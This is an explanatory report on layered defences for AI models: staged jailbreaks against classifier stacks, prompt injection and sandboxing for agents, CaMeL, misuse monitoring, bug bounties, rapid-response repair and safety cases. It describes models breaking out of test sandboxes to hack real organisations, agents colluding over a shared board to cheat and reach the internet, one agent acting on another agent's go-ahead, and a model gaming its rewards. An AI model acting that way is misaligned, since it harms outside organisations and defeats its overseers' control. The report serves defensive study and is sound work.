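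False positives increase with every layer, because a harmless request has to get past all of them. Seven layers that each independently block 1% of harmless requests would together block 6.8%. Alotaibi and Ahmed set every layer that had an adjustable threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions. Based on the layers' separate rates, the whole system should have refused 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Running one layer can change what the next one receives, so only a test of the complete system gives the true false-positive rate.

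### Breaking the layers one at a time

Even independent layers lose much of their value if an attacker can work on them separately. Suppose each of two layers lets through one in 100 random variations of an attack. If every refusal reveals which layer produced it, the attacker needs about 100 tries to beat the first layer. They can then keep the part that worked and beat the second layer in about 100 more, for a total of about 200.

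If all refusals look the same, the attacker can't tell a variation that beat one layer from one that beat neither. Both parts have to be right in the same attempt, which takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts. Revealing which layer refused lets the attacker find each part separately, as with a combination lock that clicks whenever one dial is in the right position. That takes about 200 attempts, 50 times fewer. With three layers, the difference is 300 attempts against a million.

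*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this weakness. The team built a system with a classifier for requests, a model trained to refuse, and a classifier for answers. Ordinary jailbreak methods never succeeded against the best version on ClearHarm, a set of requests chosen to be unambiguously and severely harmful. The team then developed an attack one layer at a time, while able to see which layer had refused. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

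In a third test, the team prepared the attack on a similar system of its own and then used it on the target, where it succeeded 33% of the time. This version took 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip, compared with 507, and needed few queries to the target. Hiding which layer refused would not have prevented the attack, because the team did the staged search on its own system. The 33% figure somewhat overstates what an outsider could achieve, because the team saved time by testing versions on the target's individual classifiers to pick the most promising ones, which an outsider could not normally do.

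These percentages are weak evidence about any current commercial service. The protected model had 14 billion parameters, and the classifiers were smaller open models with much less specialised training than Anthropic's. The classifiers also judged each answer only once it was complete, whereas the transferred attack would have failed against a classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it. The test favoured the defender in one respect, because the team let the system refuse 15% of harmless requests. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, calls that far more than a practical service could tolerate.

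The jump from 0% to 71% is the more general finding. The safeguards were the same in both tests, so the 0% result reflected the limits of the attacks, which nobody had designed for a layered system. McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. When they wrote, Anthropic's developer interface disclosed which component had blocked a request to Opus 4, and the researchers could infer this for GPT-5.

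### What defenders can change, and what it costs

Developers can choose safeguards that check different things. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity as well as screening requests and answers, because the reasoning may reveal that the model is complying even when its final answer is encoded. They also recommend building filters that recognise common encodings and consider the whole conversation, and training the model so that a user's instructions cannot override the developer's. Finally, they advise testing jailbreaks in combination, because a system that resists each technique alone can still fail when two are used together.

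The testers credit more than a year of work on layered defences for the most robust safeguards in their July 2026 tests. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system in July 2025. The two companies' latest models were the only ones in which the testers found no universal jailbreaks. The companies also differ from their competitors in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the result is due to layering.

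Making classifiers more independent can make them less accurate. McKenzie and colleagues kept the user's request from the classifier that checked answers, so that text designed to fool the first classifier would not reach the second. Anthropic's exchange classifier instead reads the request and the answer together. A classifier that doesn't see the request is easier to deceive with a disguised answer, and Anthropic's results suggest that the extra context helped more than independence would have, at least against human red-teamers.

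To hinder staged attacks, McKenzie and colleagues advise making every refusal look alike, for instance by having the main model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. They also suggest running a request through every stage, even after an early one has flagged it, so that all refusals take the same time. The extra computing should be modest when refusals are rare. If a service blocks 0.05% of its traffic, finishing those answers internally would add roughly 0.05% to its computing, although attackers who send many blocked requests could raise that figure.

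The delay may be a bigger problem than the extra computing. Many services display an answer while the model is still writing it, and an answer that stops halfway shows that the request got past the first check. To hide this, the service would have to hold back the whole answer until every check had finished, so all users would wait longer.

Unexplained refusals also make it harder for honest users to decide what to do next. Suppose a nurse asks about dangerous drug doses and gets a generic refusal. The subject may be off limits, the wording may have triggered the refusal by accident, or a classifier may have flagged something in the draft answer. Without knowing which, the nurse can't tell whether to rephrase the question, appeal or look elsewhere. Trying several rewordings is reasonable, but a monitoring system may classify this as an attacker searching for a jailbreak.

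A service could soften this by naming the rule or subject involved and offering an appeal, without revealing which layer acted. The developer's logs would still record the layer, so staff could correct a false positive. An attacker would learn something from the subject, but less than from the name of the layer.

McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to keep their filters and any closely related filters private, because an attacker can practise on a published copy. They suggest training filters on private data or starting from an unpublished model, so that the filters differ from anything an attacker can download. However, this secrecy prevents smaller developers from reusing the best filters and makes it harder for outside researchers to find flaws in them. A company can reduce the second problem by giving selected testers access under an agreement.

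Secrecy can also conflict with a graceful fallback. When Claude Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, users see a notice, so they know why the answer may be worse than usual. But an attacker can also learn from the notice that a classifier, rather than the model's own refusal training, stopped the request.

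## Sandboxes and permissions for AI agents

Refusal training and classifiers mostly control what a model writes. An AI agent also acts on other computer systems, so its developer has to limit what those actions can reach. An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a command, such as one to open a file. A program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. A long task can take hundreds of these turns, often with nobody watching.

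The commands run inside a sandbox, which makes some actions impossible whatever the model writes, so it can still protect people when the model is mistaken, jailbroken or deceived. It has four boundaries:

- The file boundary limits which files the agent can read or change.
- The network boundary limits which other computers it can contact.
- The credential boundary limits which passwords and keys it holds, and therefore what it can do on the systems it reaches.
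- The host boundary separates the sandbox from the machine underneath, which may be running many other sandboxes. A container, the lighter kind of sandbox, shares the host's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, which gives an agent fewer ways out.

### One poisoned page, two sandboxes

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker doesn't need to contact the agent directly. The model receives the user's request and the material as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which to obey.

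Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to update its payment software. The agent looks up installation advice on a documentation site that anyone can edit. Someone has hidden text on the page telling agents to copy any credentials and customer data they can find, send them to an outside address and delete the originals. This example assumes the worst case, in which the model follows those instructions.

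In the first setup, an engineer has lent the agent personal credentials that never expire. These give it access to the customer database and all 60 of the company's code repositories, which store its programs and their history. The agent can contact any site. In the second setup, the agent has a credential that expires after an hour and lets it read one repository and change one branch, a separate working copy of the code. The sandbox lets the agent contact only a short list of sites, including the documentation site, and a person must approve anything irreversible.

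| What is at stake | Broad credentials, open network | Narrow credential, permitted sites, approval |
|---|---|---|
| Code | All 60 repositories, to read or change | One repository to read, one branch to change |
| Customer data | Every record, to copy or delete | None, because the agent tests with made-up records |
| Stolen credentials | Work until someone cancels them | Stop working within an hour |
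| Sending data out | To any address | Only to permitted sites that accept uploads |
| Irreversible actions | Happen at once | Wait for a person |
| Repair | Replace all credentials, check 60 repositories, restore the database, inform customers | Delete the sandbox and the branch |

If the company takes 30 days to notice the first theft, 60 repositories are exposed for 720 hours each, or 43,200 repository-hours. In the second setup, the total is at most one repository-hour. The same page fooled the same model both times, so almost all of the difference comes from the carry-over.

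The restrictions depend on one another. An hour is ample time for an agent to copy a customer database if its credential grants access to the database and its network access is unrestricted. A list of permitted sites wouldn't stop an agent with broad credentials from deleting all 60 repositories.

Some risk remains even with all these safeguards in place. The agent can still write a flaw into the payment code, and a tired reviewer may approve it. Someone who receives 200 approval requests a day, nearly all harmless, will soon stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions such as deleting, publishing and paying. Data can also leak through any permitted site that accepts uploads. The restrictions also make the agent less useful, because it has to stop and ask for access when it traces a fault to a second repository.

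### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is built on the assumption that outside text will sometimes fool a model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, traces that system's basic structure to Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads web pages and emails but has no tools, so it can only return pieces of information, such as a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and calls the tools. Text on a poisoned page can't add a step to the plan because it never reaches the privileged model.

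Two models alone would not protect an agent from altered data. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send the colleague a sales report. If an attacker has replaced the address in the notes with their own, the agent follows the plan correctly and sends the report to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by labelling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy. In this example, the attacker isn't allowed to read the sales report, so the interpreter blocks the email.

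The design therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the sequence of actions or send data to someone the policy excludes. This holds however persuasive the text is, as long as the interpreter works and the policy is correct. The design does not ensure that the information is true, so a poisoned page can still make the quarantined model return a false summary, which the agent will deliver to the user.

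Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, some with planted injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and calls its task performance comparable, although it completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended system.

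CaMeL probably works less well on tasks whose steps the privileged model can't plan in advance. One example is a request to do whatever a client's email asks, because the steps depend on what the email says. A coding agent that has to read an error message before choosing its next move has a similar problem. The AgentDojo result may therefore be too optimistic for the online shop.

Two later designs extend CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events (such as "no payment before approval"), so that software can check a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the separation to groups of agents. If a database agent's tools return injected text, that text remains untrusted when it reaches the agent coordinating the work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also predicts that the separation will reduce task completion less as models get better at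 planning and writing code.

All these designs trust the user's request and the model that writes the plan. That trust would have been misplaced in several incidents in 2026, when models attacked real organisations even though no outsider had deceived them.

### Security tests with an open door

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off the classifiers that would block hacking to measure the model's full ability, so containment depends heavily on the sandbox.

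Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had built the exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the domain was not widely known and that staff missed it when they checked the name.

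Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026) reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May because of the same security issues. The shared supplier's mistake was thus a common-cause failure across competing companies.

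The table covers the incidents for which the companies have given the most detail.

| Model | What it reached | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company's credentials and several hundred rows of its production data | Very little, since the model recognised that the system was real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, and a security company's database | The public software repository PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour |
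| Internal Anthropic research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies' systems | The model stopped when it realised that the companies were real |

Anthropic had separated the tests from its sensitive internal systems and customer data, so the sandbox protected the company reasonably well, but it did little to protect anyone else. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. If a model can hack, a sandbox failure can harm other people's computers even when the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing.

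The damage stayed limited mainly because of PyPI's checks and the models' own restraint, which was unreliable. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its research model had decided to stop, but in September it reported that the model usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript. The company also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It now thought they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue.

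In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. That improvement matters, but the rate is still too high for a developer to rely on the model's behavior instead of a closed network.

These breakouts were rare in any single run. Anthropic's first review found six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 independent runs would have about a one in three chance of at least one breakout. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

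Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it, and that a test without it may underestimate a model. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed access in its own tests when, according to ABC News, an agent created fake online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. When a test allows open access, the network boundary no longer contains the agent, so operators must be able to stop it quickly.

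Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The company's new rules for testers block internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside, where the agent can't copy them. Testers must check these settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

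The rules also require testers to confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of saying that the model has no access. If that claim is false, a model may mistake a real website for part of the exercise. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open.

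Anthropic added a classifier to its own tests to look for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Irregular disabled the faulty exercise and plans to check fictional names repeatedly, since somebody may register a matching domain after the first check.

### Damage that outlasts the session

Deleting a sandbox removes what was running inside it, but many agents also keep a memory, a set of notes they read in later sessions. Suppose the poisoned page leads the shop's agent to save a note that all payment code must send a copy of each order to a certain address. The next morning, the agent reads the note in a new sandbox with a new credential, and the attack resumes. The instruction may now be more convincing because it comes from the agent's own records. Operators can reduce this risk by recording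 the source of each note, much as CaMeL labels its values, and by keeping dated copies of the memory.

Agents that exchange messages can also spread an instruction. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept images in memory. They put one specially altered image into a single agent's memory. It spread to almost all the others without further help and made them produce harmful output. The agents all used the same model, which probably helped one image affect them all.

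An instruction that passes from agent to agent spreads like an epidemic. If each affected agent passes it to two others before someone cleans its memory, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. If each passes it to an average of 0.5 others, 100 cases lead to about 100 more in total before the outbreak dies out. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without cleaning every agent at once, as long as they clean agents quickly enough that each passes the instruction to fewer than one other on average.

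Something similar happened at OpenAI without an outside attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in separate sandboxes that were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. But they shared a service for installing software packages, which had internet access. In May 2026 an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes, added their own and began to share ways of reaching the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of shared component in their principle of least common mechanism.

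In July, agents stuck on a difficult hacking test looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised by Greenblatt (2026), found that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents also gained access to 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

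Messages from other agents could override an agent's caution. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline on a shared board. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. If the system had been designed to treat messages from other agents as untrusted data, the go-ahead would have had no authority.

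The agents also lacked the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. In a test the company created afterwards, adding those used in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But with more than a thousand agents at work, a few might still find the gap and tell the rest.

### Rebuilding without bringing the problem back

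Operators have three main ways to repair the damage after an agent breaks out. They can rebuild a machine from a clean copy, which removes hidden programs even if nobody has found them. They can revoke credentials, which makes stolen ones useless. They can also roll back code or data to an earlier version.

The safest order is to isolate the affected machines and cancel the old credentials, then rebuild the machines, and issue new credentials only to clean ones. An agent that still controls a machine can steal new credentials as soon as they arrive, and an agent that has the old credentials can get back into a rebuilt machine that still accepts them.

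OpenAI's first repair failed within days. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the package service, staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They later rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new board and found another way onto the internet. OpenAI's technical report notes that these agents ran on a model trained while the first board existed. Training had also rewarded improvised communication in rare cases. The habit was probably already in the model's weights, so rebuilding the server couldn't remove it.

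On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server, in the package service's storage. It included a signing key, which they used to give themselves administrator access again. A signing key can create new credentials, so cancelling existing ones is not enough while someone still holds the key.

The second repair was much more thorough. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It replaced the software on machines it knew they had compromised, began rebuilding the whole cluster and removed the package service from that research environment. It also required new sandboxes to run in small virtual machines. The company shut down the family of models behind most of the activity and locked away their weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)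 reports that its staff closed the original vulnerability, rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials.

Developers can roll back both machines and models. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after finding signs that it was learning to game its rewards. The company resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks that had encouraged it. A rollback like this works only if a clean copy still exists when someone notices the problem, and if they can tell roughly when the problem began.

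Rollback cannot retrieve customer records an agent has already copied, or undo what a malicious package did on 15 other people's machines. The owners have to repair the damage themselves, and they can't start until they know about the breach. Anthropic began notifying the first three organisations on 27 July, roughly three months after the earliest of those attacks.

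## Detecting a breach, closing accounts and repairing the safeguard

Repair can't begin until somebody notices the breach, which can take a long time even when nobody is hiding it. For 11 months Anthropic ran conversations with contractors without the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A missing classifier is easy to overlook because conversations without it look normal to the people having them.

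After noticing a breach, a developer has to judge how serious it is, stop people from exploiting it, repair the safeguard, check the repair and look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In practice these steps overlap. For example, a developer may close an attacker's account before anyone understands how the attack worked.

### Watching many requests at once

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss an attack whose parts all look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where a single message carries out a harmful purpose, from decomposition, where an attacker spreads the purpose over many messages. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking parts, sends them to a strong, protected model, and combines the answers using a weaker model on their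 own computer. Someone trying to get a remote job under a false identity might use this method to polish a CV and practise interview answers. Both are ordinary requests, and neither would reveal the scheme to a monitor that checks it alone.

A monitor that uses earlier conversations has a better chance of catching an attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes one that groups past conversations by similarity and reads the most relevant groups alongside each new request. In simulated traffic, it caught more attacks, and caught them earlier, than a standard monitor built on the same language model, and it added little delay to most requests. But it worked much better when there was 10 times as much ordinary traffic as attack traffic than when there was 100 times as much. A large public service probably has far more harmless traffic per attack than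 either test.

Attackers can also hide harmful requests among harmless ones. In the hardest part of the *Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, every second request is harmless and unrelated to the attacker's task. When the attacker uses an agent, the agent often does something suspicious, such as collecting passwords, several steps before it completes the main harm, which helps the defender. Even a request that the model refuses can expose the rest of the attack if the monitor flags it.

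The hardest case is an attacker with many accounts. Suppose ten accounts each ask one question about the same unusual chemical process. They could belong to one group that pools the answers, or to ten students with the same assignment. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tests this problem by keeping the visible requests identical while changing who is behind them. Better text analysis can't solve it because the text is the same in both cases. The developer needs other evidence, such as shared payment details, and a careful attacker will try not to leave any.

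Some checks are too slow to run before the user gets an answer. Anthropic's plan for its stricter ASL-3 protections therefore includes more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards. The plan also exempts some users from the classifiers that block answers, so detecting misuse by those users depends more on later review. Monitors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, although the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable as a signal.

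All of this requires the developer to keep records of what people ask, often about their health, work or legal problems. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't retain their data. A live classifier can still screen those customers' requests, but the developer can't search past requests after learning of a new attack. As a compromise, the developer could keep only the classifier's scores. Staff could then spot a sudden run of suspicious requests without storing their content, but they couldn't work out what the attacker had obtained.

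### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a weakness and report it privately. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for such reports, for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks. The company also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

A bounty report is more useful for repair than a monitor's warning because it usually includes a working example and an explanation. It also gives the developer a head start if the finder keeps quiet. Suppose 20 people are equally likely to be the first to find a certain jailbreak, and 19 would report it while one would misuse it. The developer has a 95% chance of hearing about the jailbreak before the person who would misuse it finds it. For 12 such jailbreaks, the chance that every one is first found by someone who would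 report it is only about 54%.

People are more likely to report a jailbreak if the bounty programme treats them well. A researcher who expects a slow reply or an argument about the rules may publish the jailbreak instead, and a criminal may pay more for it than the bounty does. A bounty that rewards only universal jailbreaks also gives people little reason to report a narrow one that could still do serious harm.

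### Deciding what a report means

To assess a report, staff need the exact prompts and answers, the model version, the number of attempts it took, and what the attacker could have done with other tools. A severity rating can help compare cases, but it doesn't show whether the model did anything wrong.

That disagreement arose within days of Fable 5's launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with prompts alone, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. The Amazon researchers' report led to a different argument. Willison (2026) quoted a critic who said the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If the critic is right, any repair will block some useful work, and the developer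 has to decide whether the breach is bad enough to justify that.

A weakness can also look minor to each company but matter because so many share it. In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that handles reports of software flaws, described two jailbreaks that worked on most leading chatbots with almost identical wording. The group rated them as low severity on their own but warned that their reach increased the risk. DeepSeek replied that it considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. That may be accurate, but the jailbreak is just as useful to an attacker either way.

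### Closing accounts

While staff work on a repair, they can limit the damage by closing the accounts involved. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group had broken its work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic says it spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. A few of the intrusions had succeeded, and closing an account doesn't recover what the attacker has already taken.

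Banning an account delays an attacker by about as long as it takes to open another. Suppose a service closes an account after ten flagged requests, and an attacker needs 1,000 flagged requests to develop a jailbreak. The attacker will use up 100 accounts, which adds about eight hours of work if each takes five minutes to open. If an identity check increases that time to eight hours per account, it adds 800 hours. Such delays matter most for attacks that raise many flags, like the automated search that defeated Anthropic's classifiers.

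Attackers can get around identity checks by buying or stealing other people's accounts. Checks also exclude honest users who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they leave the developer with a store of personal data that is a target for thieves. Having too little information about users also causes problems. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

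On a large service, even a low error rate can produce many mistaken bans. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 of 10 million users, 1,000 people could lose their accounts. A temporary suspension and a human review reduce that harm, but they give a real attacker more time. A ban also stops only the people the developer has identified, so anyone else who knows the technique can keep using it until the developer repairs the safeguard.

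### Learning to block an attack from one example

The obvious repair is to train a classifier on the reported jailbreak, but the classifier may learn to recognise only that wording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to block the attack's variants too. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak, asked it to summarise the strategy and had it write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts at this for each kind of attack, then retrained a small classifier on the results and on harmless requests from real users. The classifier checks each request before it reaches the main model.

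The team used six kinds of attack against three language models. After retraining on just one example of each kind, the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen, such as attacks using a different cipher, by 93.6%.

The machine-written examples accounted for much of the improvement. When the team retrained the classifier on the original jailbreaks alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both sets of tests. With all the generated examples, the rate was about 1.3%. In a simpler repair, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to block. This also worked well against new attacks of the same kinds, but it lost much more of its effect against the variants, as expected of a method that looks for particular wording.

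Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained classifier to keep its original refusal rate, and in the test it refused only slightly more harmless requests. The increase may be somewhat larger in practice, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection. The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, which is much easier with a known set of attacks than in live traffic.

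A persistent attacker can still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. If a variant worked half the time before the repair, it would work about 3% of the time afterwards, giving an attacker a roughly even chance of success within 22 independent attempts. Blocking variants and closing accounts therefore work better together, since an attacker who has to make many failed attempts is easier to catch.

Later work supports the case for frequent updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing classifier, without retraining it, on three kinds of jailbreak it had not seen. The classifier detected 50% of one kind, 20% of another and 12% of the third. The closest public case from a leading commercial model is Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. The repair did about as well against the reported technique as Peng's classifier did against familiar attacks, but it took more than two weeks. *Rapid Poison* (2026)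 found that attackers can corrupt the training examples in a rapid-response system, so developers also need to protect the repair process.

### Checking that the repair worked

A developer should test a repair with the original prompts, new variants and a large set of harmless requests. Running the original prompt once proves little, because a model's answers vary. If an attack still succeeds 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The tests also have to cover every product that uses the model, since a fix may reach the chatbot but not the developer interface.

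Outsiders often can't tell whether any of this has happened. In March and April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center told Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others about the two shared jailbreaks. It reported in a public note on 25 April that affected companies had changed their services to prevent the attacks. But the note lists the status of six of its seven companies as unknown, with no statement recorded. The repairs may well have worked, but customers can't tell from the note.

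One of those two jailbreaks may still be open. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported in December that a researcher had found Claude vulnerable to a jailbreak with the same name, using exactly the same prompts as before. Anthropic had marked his earlier report as resolved and, he said, didn't answer his later messages. The account rests on the researcher's word. If it is correct, either the original repair never worked or a later model or classifier did not retain it. The second explanation is plausible because refusal training carries over unevenly from one model generation to the next.

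Developers would catch both kinds of failure if they kept every reported jailbreak in a permanent test set and ran the whole set before each release. Outside testing adds some protection against a company judging its own work too generously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong. A configuration problem prevented the UK institute from verifying GPT-5.5's final repair.

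A breach at one company can also prompt another to search for the same weakness. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, and within six days it was notifying the organisations its models had attacked. It could act this quickly because it had kept the transcripts. It could presumably have run the same search months earlier, but had no particular reason to. By September it had traced all four known incidents to exercises built by the same outside partner, as Stan reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

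### A safety case based on effort and repair time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the model's contribution to expected harm stays below a fixed threshold.

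The argument starts with red-teamers, who try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person completes and how long they spend getting past the safeguards. Red-teamers keep their accounts throughout, because bans would interrupt the work and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which a separate team measures.

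The imaginary developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could finish the entire set of requests before the next update, whereas a real novice would need time to act on the answers. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so they have the test system update after every three completed requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

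The next step turns effort into risk. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests a novice completes, *Q* the number they would complete per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the total time they spend getting past the safeguards. Then

chance of success with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance of success without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days.

Safeguards slow the novice's progress rather than stop it. Suppose a novice can use three answers a day and will give up after 20 days. Without safeguards, they complete 60 requests. If each request takes an extra half-day to unlock, they complete only 24, as many as they would have completed in eight days without safeguards. If they also lose an account after every six requests and need a day to replace it, they complete 20.

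The developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time people might be willing to spend, then multiplies it by the expected number of attempts per year and the damage from a successful one. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to find how much risk the model adds. Experts have to estimate most of these inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

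In the simulated worst case, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk doesn't jump at once, because novices still need time to use what they learn. With the example's settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to correct the problem within one month, by restricting access to the model if nothing else works, so it has time to spare.

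In the simulation, the three months run from the appearance of the jailbreak, but a developer can start that month of repair only after discovering it. If discovery takes ten weeks, a four-week repair finishes in week 14, about a week too late. Anthropic's missing biology classifiers went uncorrected for 11 months. That gap affected contractors and not the general public, but its length makes it doubtful that developers will detect breaches quickly.

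The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt the harm, although publicity might. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks, not state-backed groups with trained staff. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

### When faster repair matters more than fewer breaches

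One hypothetical service has 12 breaches a year and repairs each in six days. Another has only two a year but takes 30 days to repair each. Which is better depends on how the harm builds up.

| Assumption | 12 breaches, each repaired in 6 days | 2 breaches, each repaired in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of people use each jailbreak every day | 72 days of exposure a year | 60 days of exposure a year |
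| The number of users doubles every three days | about 390 harmful answers a year | about 22,100 harmful answers a year |
| The harm takes 14 days of unbroken access | No breach lasts long enough | Both breaches last long enough |
| One answer is enough to do the harm | 12 opportunities a year | 2 opportunities a year |

The second row starts with one person per jailbreak and uses the rates from the earlier forum example, four requests a day with 90% useful answers. The service with six times as many breaches produces about 57 times fewer harmful answers because it stops each jailbreak before many people have it. The other service would have to cut its breaches to about one every 28 years to do equally well without speeding up its repairs.

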